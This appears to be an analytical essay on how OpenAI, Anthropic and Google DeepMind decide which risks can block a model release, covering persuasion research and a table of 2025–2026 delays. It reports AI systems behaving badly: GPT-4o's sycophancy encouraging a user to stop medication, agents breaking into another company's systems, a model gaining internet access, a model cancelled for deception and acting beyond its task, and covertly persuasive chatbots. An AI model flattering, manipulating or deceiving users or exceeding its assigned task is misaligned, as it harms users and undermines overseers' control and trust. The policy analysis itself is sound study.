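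Anthropic still makes two firm promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are probably causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a close competitor is careless. In cases the promises do not cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

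For other models, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether the risks are acceptable. The company explains its reasoning in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each release, though a significantly more capable public model gets its own analysis. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

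OpenAI's framework has a stricter default than Anthropic's. Under it, OpenAI holds back a dangerous model, and evidence about competitors can only loosen that rule. Anthropic's firm promises apply only once it has such evidence.

Anthropic still promises to maintain its current protections against known biological weapons, but it has dropped its unconditional promise to stop if protections against catastrophic risks fall short. Help with biological weapons was therefore a weaker formal ground for blocking a release in 2026 than in 2023, although nobody had reclassified it as an ethical issue. Anthropic's stated reason for the change was competition. This is evidence that commercial pressure alone can weaken the rules for blocking a release, but it does not show why those rules never covered bias.

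### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI treats a risk as a Tracked Category only if it meets five criteria, which the company based partly on Meta's framework:

1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
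4. *Net new*: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost, using the tools available in 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

No criterion mentions ethics. According to OpenAI, help with a biological weapon meets all five. For comparison, thousands of employers might rank job applications with one model that places people with certain names below equally qualified applicants.

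Both harms have a *plausible* path. In the weapons case, a novice asks the model why a laboratory procedure failed, corrects the mistake and eventually produces a pathogen. The path is shorter in the hiring case, because the employer only has to read the ranking and interview someone else. But OpenAI requires a path to *severe* harm, so discrimination meets this criterion only if it also meets the third.

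Hiring discrimination may be more *measurable* than biological attacks. Researchers can submit identical applications under different names and compare the rankings, which is close to observing the harm itself. Nobody can run a comparable trial of a biological attack, so OpenAI relies on proxies such as questions about laboratory errors. Still, the criterion requires tests of capability, and discrimination is a tendency rather than a capability. OpenAI could easily change that wording. Its Research Categories already cover a model's "propensity" to underperform on tests, and the company now runs alignment tests that can block its own staff from using a model.

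Biological weapons are clearly *severe*. Discrimination kills few people directly, so it would have to qualify through economic damage. If 10 million applicants each lost $20,000 in earnings, the total would be $200 billion. But an employer who rejects one applicant usually hires another, who earns the wage instead, so the net damage might be small even though one group had lost $200 billion to another. A dollar total therefore leaves out most of what people object to in discrimination, which is who bears the loss and why.

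Whether a harm is *net new* depends on how someone describes it. Hiring discrimination seems not to count, because employers discriminated long before 2021. States could also make biological weapons before 2021, but that risk counts because OpenAI describes it narrowly, as novices making them. Hiring discrimination might count too if it were described just as narrowly, as one model applying the same bias at thousands of employers at once, so that a rejected applicant meets it again at the next company.

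The last criterion, that a harm be *instantaneous or irremediable*, separates the cases more clearly. Nobody can bring back people who have died in an epidemic, but a developer can correct a biased model, and an employer can reconsider applicants or compensate them. These remedies are incomplete, because many applicants would never learn why they were rejected and could not recover the lost years of a career. Discrimination probably still does not meet the criterion, since it can be partly remedied.

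Severity is therefore the main reason risks are excluded, though the last criterion and a broad reading of "net new" also contribute. The same criteria also exclude technical faults that do limited damage, such as an invented citation in a legal brief. Nuclear weapons are severe enough, but OpenAI excludes them because it cannot fully study them.

Emotional dependence is a harder case than discrimination. If a chatbot with 500 million users contributed to suicide or grave self-harm in one of every 100,000, that would be 5,000 people, which is severe by OpenAI's definition, and the deaths could not be remedied. This kind of chatbot may also be new since 2021. The case would mainly lack good evidence of the rate and a test that could predict the harm before release. If researchers supplied both and OpenAI still left the issue out, difficulty of measurement would no longer explain the omission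 well.

Anthropic's policy shows that a company can set a threshold without having a good test. In July 2026, the company acknowledged that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", but kept it in revised form. Earlier that year, Anthropic (2026) had said that ruling out that a model had crossed an older version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, the company wrote reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. It could respond similarly to weak tests of emotional dependence.

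Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe also find OpenAI's criteria too narrow. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the framework applies only to dangers that someone has already named and can measure. On this view, the criteria would miss unforeseen technical dangers as well as discrimination.

The criteria are worded neutrally, but the people who chose them may still have been influenced by whether a risk was labelled ethics or engineering. OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion from the risks that can stop a release, and its staff may have decided on the list of risks before writing the criteria to justify it. The framework also does not explain which criteria bias fails to meet. Values openly enter the release decision at a later stage too. One argument OpenAI accepts for the safety of a dangerous model is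 that the model "consistently applies human values in novel settings", and a company cannot check that without deciding which values count.

### Two definitions of severe harm

Two OpenAI documents set different thresholds for severity. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is in the third of the five criteria. The newer Frontier Governance Framework covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 300 people would meet the newer threshold but not the older one.

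If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the older threshold is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. Under the older threshold, $200 billion of damage counts as much as 2,000 deaths, or $100 million per death, compared with $1 billion for 50 deaths, or $20 million per death, under the newer one. OpenAI presumably did not mean either figure as the price of a life, and the lower threshold follows California's law. But setting a threshold for both deaths and damage still requires choosing an amount of money to rank alongside a number of deaths.

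Better measurement could not show which definition is right. Researchers might estimate how many people an attack would kill, but a company would still have to decide how many deaths should justify a delay. OpenAI says it set its threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. This is a reasonable way to allocate effort, but it is also a value judgement of the kind Rudner described. Anthropic's general definition gives no number and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning. For new biological weapons, Anthropic makes a comparison with events at least as bad as COVID-19.

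Lowering the threshold from thousands of deaths to 50 would do little to make discrimination grounds for stopping a release, because the newer definition counts losses from a single incident. Bias in hiring consists of many separate decisions, and hardly any of them would cost $1 billion. For such bias to stop a release, OpenAI would have to add up small harms across people or count unfair treatment as severe in itself.

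### What OpenAI's wording permits

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) examines what the framework's wording obliges OpenAI to do. It uses affordance theory, which researchers developed to study how an object's design makes some actions easier and others harder, to identify which actions the policy requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows. It also uses the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks drawn from published classifications, to see how many of those risks the policy covers.

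One analysis found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of the catalogued risks. It also concluded that the framework encourages the company to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

The finding about the chief executive is well supported, since the Safety Advisory Group only advises and nothing obliges the board to intervene. The finding about "Medium" models depends more on interpretation. OpenAI dropped that term from the 2025 version because the level had played no part in its process, so the finding concerns models that fall short of High. The advisory group may recommend no further action for these models, which clearly allows a release, though it is debatable whether it encourages one.

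A policy could cover few of a catalogue's entries and still cover the worst dangers, because minor and catastrophic risks get one entry each. The study also examines only one version of one company's policy, and other researchers might classify some of the policy's sentences differently. It still supports the exclusion claim in a general form, because most recognised risks of AI, technical or ethical, cannot stop a release under OpenAI's policy.

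### Should the gate be narrow?

OpenAI says it lets only a narrow set of risks stop a release mainly to stay focused, and Anthropic likewise says it wants its policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. The argument has some force, because staff have limited time before a launch. If dozens of issues could each stop a release, executives would probably get used to overriding objections and might then also override a warning about a pathogen.

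Another reason to limit which risks can stop a release is that some are hard to test. If nobody has agreed in advance what counts as failure, the people who want to launch can argue about the standard after seeing the result. Keeping the list short may also protect safety rules from partisan disputes. If a company could block a model for political slant, each new government would have a reason to press for its own idea of neutrality, and voters who disliked that test might distrust the tests for weapons too.

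Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on the 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, replies that safety work was always broader than preventing catastrophes. OpenAI also uses the word "safety" broadly in its own documents. It listed work on bias as part of its approach to safety in 2023, and it still says its safety measures cover many harms too small for the Preparedness Framework. But Nelson's reply, like Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, leaves open which safety problems should stop a release.

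OpenAI's current arrangements are better evidence against the argument from focus. The company maintains two lists of risks with different severity thresholds, and the same advisory group makes recommendations under both. When regulators required a broader list, OpenAI added one and kept its original framework. It could add a separate check for discrimination, with its own test and decision-maker, without changing its rules on biological weapons. The extra check would take time and sometimes delay a useful model, so the company would still have to show that the harm was serious enough to justify the check.

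The argument about partisanship is strong for a model's opinions on immigration but much weaker for ranking job applicants by name, because many countries already prohibit employers from discriminating that way. A policy that lets only a few risks stop a release is therefore easier to defend when it leaves out political neutrality than when it leaves out tests for unlawful discrimination. A company that treats both as "bias" may exclude discrimination for reasons that apply only to political opinions.

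### Written rules and actual practice

A company's written policy can fall behind its practice. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, because it had not yet specified what safeguards that level would need. The update was still unfinished in August 2026, when the company thought Astra might have reached Critical. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and was still working on a framework for its new practices at the end of that month. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls for each stage from research to release. Many of these controls were missing from the 2025 text.

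A lab's practice can also be weaker than readers of its policy assume. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Staffing is hard to judge from a policy too. The framework assigns duties to the advisory group and to executives, but it does not show whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, a point Constantin described as disputed.

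In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Leaving out these techniques can make a model look less dangerous than it is, but Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It now promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether its decisions were sound.

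Finally, executives can stop a release over a risk that no framework lists. Anthropic made this explicit in April 2026 by adding that it remains free to pause development in any circumstances it considers appropriate. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would allow executives to hold back a model because it gave biased answers, but would not require them to.

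## How persuasion and manipulation moved between categories

From December 2023 until April 2025, OpenAI treated persuasion as a risk that could stop a release. It then removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, to its own framework. The underlying worry, that someone could use a model to alter what large numbers of people believe or do, hardly changed in that time. Testing the labelling claim requires a case in which a risk's description and position change while the facts stay much the same, and persuasion comes closer to this than bias does.

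### Persuasion as a tracked risk

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It intended them as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently written that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

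OpenAI rated a model by the kind of human persuasion it could match, because the model would then make that kind of persuasion almost free. There were four levels:

- *Low*: as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- *Medium*: as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or as a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- *High*: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections.
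- *Critical*: able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or lower. The same rule covered persuasion and weapons. The scale also let evaluators compare a model's persuasiveness with that of a newspaper column without making a value judgment about where honest argument ends and manipulation begins.

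OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes how the company applied the scale in 2024. People read articles by the model or chatted with it about political topics, and OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. Overall, the model was no more persuasive than the writers, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases, which put its text marginally at Medium. OpenAI rated voice Low after surveying more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. The model's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human ones, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person.

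GPT-4o was rated Medium for persuasion and Low in every other category. A model's overall rating was its highest category rating, so GPT-4o was rated Medium overall. OpenAI also gave o1, a reasoning model it released later that year, a Medium for persuasion. Neither rating delayed a release, but a rating one level higher would have required OpenAI to hold the model back until safeguards lowered the rating.

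The system card also discusses users' emotional reliance on the model. During early testing, some people spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. OpenAI said it would study this further but did not rate the risk. Persuasion and emotional reliance both concern how a conversation affects the user, but only persuasion could stop a release, even though it is arguably the more political of the two. Evidently, in 2024 a risk could still be grounds for stopping a release when its subject was politically contested.

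### The removal in April 2025

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion to three other places: the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave; its restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and its investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. The Model Spec can shape a model before launch, but none of the three makes a launch depend on a persuasion score.

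In the framework, OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria these risks fail.

Persuasion seems to meet most of the criteria. It can be measured, since OpenAI had already done so. Propaganda is old, but the "net new" criterion takes account of cost, and in 2021 nobody could hold individual conversations with millions of voters for almost nothing. Severe harm is harder to establish, because the people a model persuades must still act. But if an influence campaign during an epidemic convinced a million people to refuse a vaccine that would have saved one in 200 of them, 5,000 people would die, which is severe by OpenAI's definition.

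The remaining requirement is that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. thezvi could find no other technical ground for excluding persuasion, and thought this one was poor. He argued that people can normally notice a harm and fix it, but a very persuasive model might convince them not to. His argument is most convincing for models near the old Critical level. Elections are a more ordinary example, since a voter may change their mind back within weeks but the result can stand for years. Persuasion fails the criterion only if OpenAI considers just the changed opinion and ignores what people did while they held it.

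OpenAI kept the parts of its persuasion category that would help a hacker or a misbehaving model, and moved out the part that concerns public opinion. In 2023 the category had included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. In 2025 deception reappeared under "Undermining Safeguards" and social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy", both Research Categories. Persuasion of the public was not even made a Research Category, although nuclear weapons were.

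This split is the best evidence in OpenAI's documents for the labelling claim, because the company kept the technical parts of one category and removed the political part, calling it a problem for society. The evidence is not conclusive. A model that deceives its overseers could defeat the safeguards against every other tracked risk, which is a good reason to keep tracking deception regardless of its label. The new description and the new position also appeared in the same document, so outsiders cannot tell which came first.

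Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported reactions to the change. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, objected that persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. An AI safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, defended the change because persuasion is, he said, hard to evaluate before deployment and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than weapons or cyberattacks.

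### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reports that the level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in specified high-stakes contexts. This is narrower than OpenAI's old scale, since writing a good opinion piece would not qualify a model, but somebody still has to decide which contexts have high stakes and which influence counts as manipulation.

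In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described how it tests models for manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets a comparison without AI, and the other two use a model that the researchers steer, explicitly in one group and non-explicitly in the other. The researchers then measure attitudes again, check whether behaviour has changed, and debrief everyone. They assess whether the manipulation works (*efficacy*) and how readily the model attempts it (*propensity*). A model that manipulates people only on instruction calls for different safeguards from one that does it unprompted.

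Google DeepMind still called the threshold "exploratory" at that point, but kept it the following month. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the same release rule to manipulation as to weapons and cyberattacks. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", which is set below the critical level, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If it has reached the critical level, the company may release it externally only after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

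In making that judgement, Google DeepMind has discretion to consider what other public models can do, and it says the added risk is probably low if similar models have few safeguards. Several companies' models are already persuasive, so this allowance could weaken the manipulation gate considerably. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less severe harm. Neither manipulation nor cyberattacks got one, so leaving out manipulation does not look like a judgement about ethics.

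Within half a year, two companies with access to much the same research moved the same risk in opposite directions. How each company chooses risks explains more than the state of measurement or a general belief that persuasion is political, since neither of those can explain both moves. Google DeepMind starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, which can include harm that builds up slowly, while OpenAI had just adopted a criterion that tends to exclude such harm.

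### A risk without tiers

In May 2026 harmful manipulation appeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The most likely reason for its return is that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess this risk.

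Manipulation returned to OpenAI's framework only in part, because the framework sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the area is new, and believes that monitoring after deployment may suit these risks better than evaluating models beforehand. The general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk still applies, but OpenAI has not said what level of manipulation risk would be unacceptable.

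Newness is a weak explanation for the lack of published tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI had written four levels for persuasion in 2023 and rated models against them. The company could reply that persuasion and harmful manipulation differ, since a model may be very persuasive without harming anyone. But it published tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of them as exploratory.

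The law therefore put manipulation back on a list without giving it a working gate.

### What researchers measured in 2026

Two large studies have since tested how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the main design, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

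The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also moved opinion by 8.2 points more than randomly recruited members of the public did. Debaters who then trained against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

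AI's advantage came from volume. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When restricted to human speed and length, AI did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations were more persuasive when they contained more checkable claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

In the last experiment, AI and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence.

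Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The Medium level on OpenAI's 2023 scale was an AI as persuasive as a conversation with a randomly chosen person. AI has clearly passed that level, but the next one, High, was a "country-wide change agent", and nobody has run a trial comparing AI with one. If OpenAI had kept the scale, it would have had to decide whether beating champion debaters and professional canvassers counts as High, which would have blocked release until safeguards lowered the rating. This is close to the situation Bogen had worried about.

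All of these participants had agreed to talk with someone who wanted to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had an openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

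| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks it had done so with only a third of the people it was supposed to influence. Even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, 40% never encountered the subject. The instructions themselves seem to have worked. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media, a chatbot with a similar covert prompt shifted their views by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because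 a chatbot cannot make its users listen to an argument.

Their result is reassuring about the threat of a company secretly steering its own chatbot on a single issue, but we learn less from it about a campaign that contacts voters itself. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, and there the persuader chooses the subject. The estimate of 1 point is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Even 1 point could matter if a dominant chatbot pushed everyone the same way, because the margin changes by two points if one voter in a hundred switches from no to yes.

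### Does measurability explain the moves?

Researchers can measure persuasion, and OpenAI could do so before it dropped persuasion as a risk category. OpenAI therefore didn't drop it because it was hard to measure in the ordinary sense.

A narrower version of the explanation fits better. The tenfold gap between the open and covert treatments suggests that a persuasiveness score may not meet OpenAI's criterion, which requires tests that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. A company could accurately measure how well a model argues and still have little idea how many people it will sway. Velez and colleagues published their evidence 19 months after OpenAI's decision, so it cannot have been the reason for the change, though the unnamed researcher who defended the change had a similar doubt.

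But OpenAI's biology tests are also only proxies for harm. If a loose connection between score and harm were enough to disqualify a risk, it would also disqualify help with biological weapons.

### Harm that depends on use and distribution

The companies' better answer is that the harm depends on who uses the model, for what purpose, and how many people they reach. Models have raised money for Save the Children with the same ability that could convince voters of a lie. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A model would get the same score on a pre-release test whichever way people later used it. After release, monitors can at least look for signs of an influence operation, such as many accounts pushing one message. They may also have time to act, because a campaign has to win people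 over one by one, while a single successful biological attack could kill thousands.

This is a good argument for monitoring, but it does not show that manipulation should never hold up a release. Cyber capabilities also help both attackers and defenders, and OpenAI can hold up a release over those. It counts monitoring among the safeguards that can justify releasing a model with High capability. For manipulation, it could stage mock influence operations before a launch and delay the release if its monitors missed too many. A company can monitor a model only if it runs the model itself, so a developer that publishes the weights would need some other protection.

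OpenAI's other remedy, support for standards that record where content came from, can help expose a fake video but is less useful against an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

Cost may also matter. AI lost its advantage over coached debaters only when it had to wait about a minute and a half and then reply in about 50 words, which would ruin a chatbot for most customers. This makes Etzioni's suspicion about revenue somewhat plausible, but it is not evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were thinking. They also had cheaper options, such as the limits on political campaigning that they chose.

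Monitoring and release gates are both meant for cases where the manipulator is someone other than the company. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer its users by changing a chatbot's instructions or training. Staff who watch for misuse by customers would have difficulty stopping that, and so would a safety group whose advice the chief executive can overrule.

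## What has delayed, blocked or reversed AI releases

Executives can act on concerns that no policy lists, so the claim that issues outside the gates seldom stop a release (the consequence claim) depends on what companies have held back. This table lists the main cases at OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in 2025 and 2026, including pauses in training, because they delay later releases.

| Event | Concern | How the company described it | What it held back | How long | Who decided | Before or after release? |
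|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery, and encouragement of anger and impulsive acts | A "sycophantic" model | Nothing at first, then the whole update | Users had it for up to five days | OpenAI | After |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Misuse of a model that nobody can recall | More tests in "high-risk areas" | The whole model | About three weeks, after an earlier delay | OpenAI | Before |
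| Erotica for verified adults, October 2025 to March 2026 | Access by minors, emotional dependence | Better age checks, then other priorities | A feature of ChatGPT | Past its December date, then indefinitely | OpenAI | Before |
| Pause in reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Agents that broke into another company's systems | Securing research environments | Training of the latest models | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | OpenAI | Before |
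| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Cyberattacks | Possible Critical capability, later confirmed | Parts of development, the release, and the most advanced cyber functions | Release on 3 September; limits on cyber functions lasted longer | OpenAI | Before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mainly cyberattacks | Access for selected organisations | General access | No public end date at launch | Anthropic | At release |
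| Pause in training and evaluation, September 2026 | A research model that gained limited internet access | Work on safety and security | Work on the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Before |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception, and actions beyond the assigned task | Failure to meet safety standards | The whole model | Cancelled, according to most reports | OpenAI | Before |
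| Delay to pre-training, disclosed November 2026 | Security | Time for more security | Early training of a recent model | Not disclosed | Anthropic | Before |

Two of the nine cases, the GPT-4o update and the plan for erotica, concern flattery, emotional dependence or sexual content. The other seven concern cyberattacks, security, misuse or models that go beyond their instructions, and none of the nine concerns bias.

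### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. In its fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials at US agencies, collects reports from users, including one in which the model endorsed a person's decision to stop taking their medication.

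The fault arose during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate an agreeable answer above a better one, and OpenAI thinks the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

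OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch, and only some of the checks could stop it:

- Safety evaluations could block a launch. Most of them covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- Tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress from one model to the next.
- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality served as a proxy for how useful the model would be.
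- Experienced staff talked to the model at length in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
- In A/B tests, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

None of OpenAI's launch tests covered sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but that research was not part of the launch process.

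The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

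The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a fault that lasted a few days could reach many people.

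The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault because they measured whether people liked the model's answers, and the new reward had trained the model to give answers that people rate highly. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both the reward and the tests. The testers were the only people in a position to notice the problem, and their role was only advisory.

A written rule against sycophancy did not help either. OpenAI's Model Spec already contained one, but no launch test enforced it. Nine days before the rollout began, OpenAI had made the Model Spec part of its replacement for the persuasion gate. The GPT-4o episode suggests that such a rule can do little when no launch depends on it.

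OpenAI's account gives little support to the labelling claim. The company had given sycophancy the same status as hallucination and deception, which most people would call technical faults. The tests that could block a release mainly covered misuse, and only weaker checks covered a model's effects on ordinary users. Testers also had no sycophancy score to weigh against the good results from users, so the difficulty of measuring sycophancy and the model's commercial appeal both favoured a launch.

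### What became of OpenAI's promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that can block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or "qualitative signals" when it had no precise test, even if A/B tests looked good.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's published reports for tests of sycophancy and emotional reliance, pass marks for those tests, and any launch the company delayed because of a poor result, but they cannot watch it make these decisions.

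OpenAI did build the tests. Its GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, gave the main model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In October 2025 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The company built these tests around cases its models still handled badly, so the error rates do not indicate how often the models fail in normal use. OpenAI used the tests to compare the August version of ChatGPT's default model with the version it launched on 3 October, and published the comparison after that launch.

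In its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI included emotional reliance among six tests for users under 18. Astra did better on all six than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it tests models without their outer safeguards to ensure that their behaviour "meets our safety bar", but it did not say what score would meet that bar. The results therefore show improvement, but not whether either model was good enough.

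Sycophancy became harder to find in these reports. The chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment in OpenAI's Astra card have no heading for it, although tests under other headings may overlap with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two smaller models, has a heading for a new mental-health benchmark.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) moves the assessment of biological, cyber and self-improvement risks close to the front. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High for self-improvement, and that Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol were both rated Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI has no equivalent rating for sycophancy or emotional reliance, and does not appear to have announced a delay to any model over either.

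Personality problems did not delay the release of GPT-6.2. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes Altman's launch message, which conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead" to make its models nice to work with. Mowshowitz also found that most feedback on the new Astra was negative and that the model often misread what users wanted. OpenAI may reasonably have judged that an awkward manner was too small a problem to justify a delay. It had promised to consider personality as a blocking concern, not to block every model with a personality problem. But without a pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI weighed the problem and decided to launch anyway or has stopped applying its promise.

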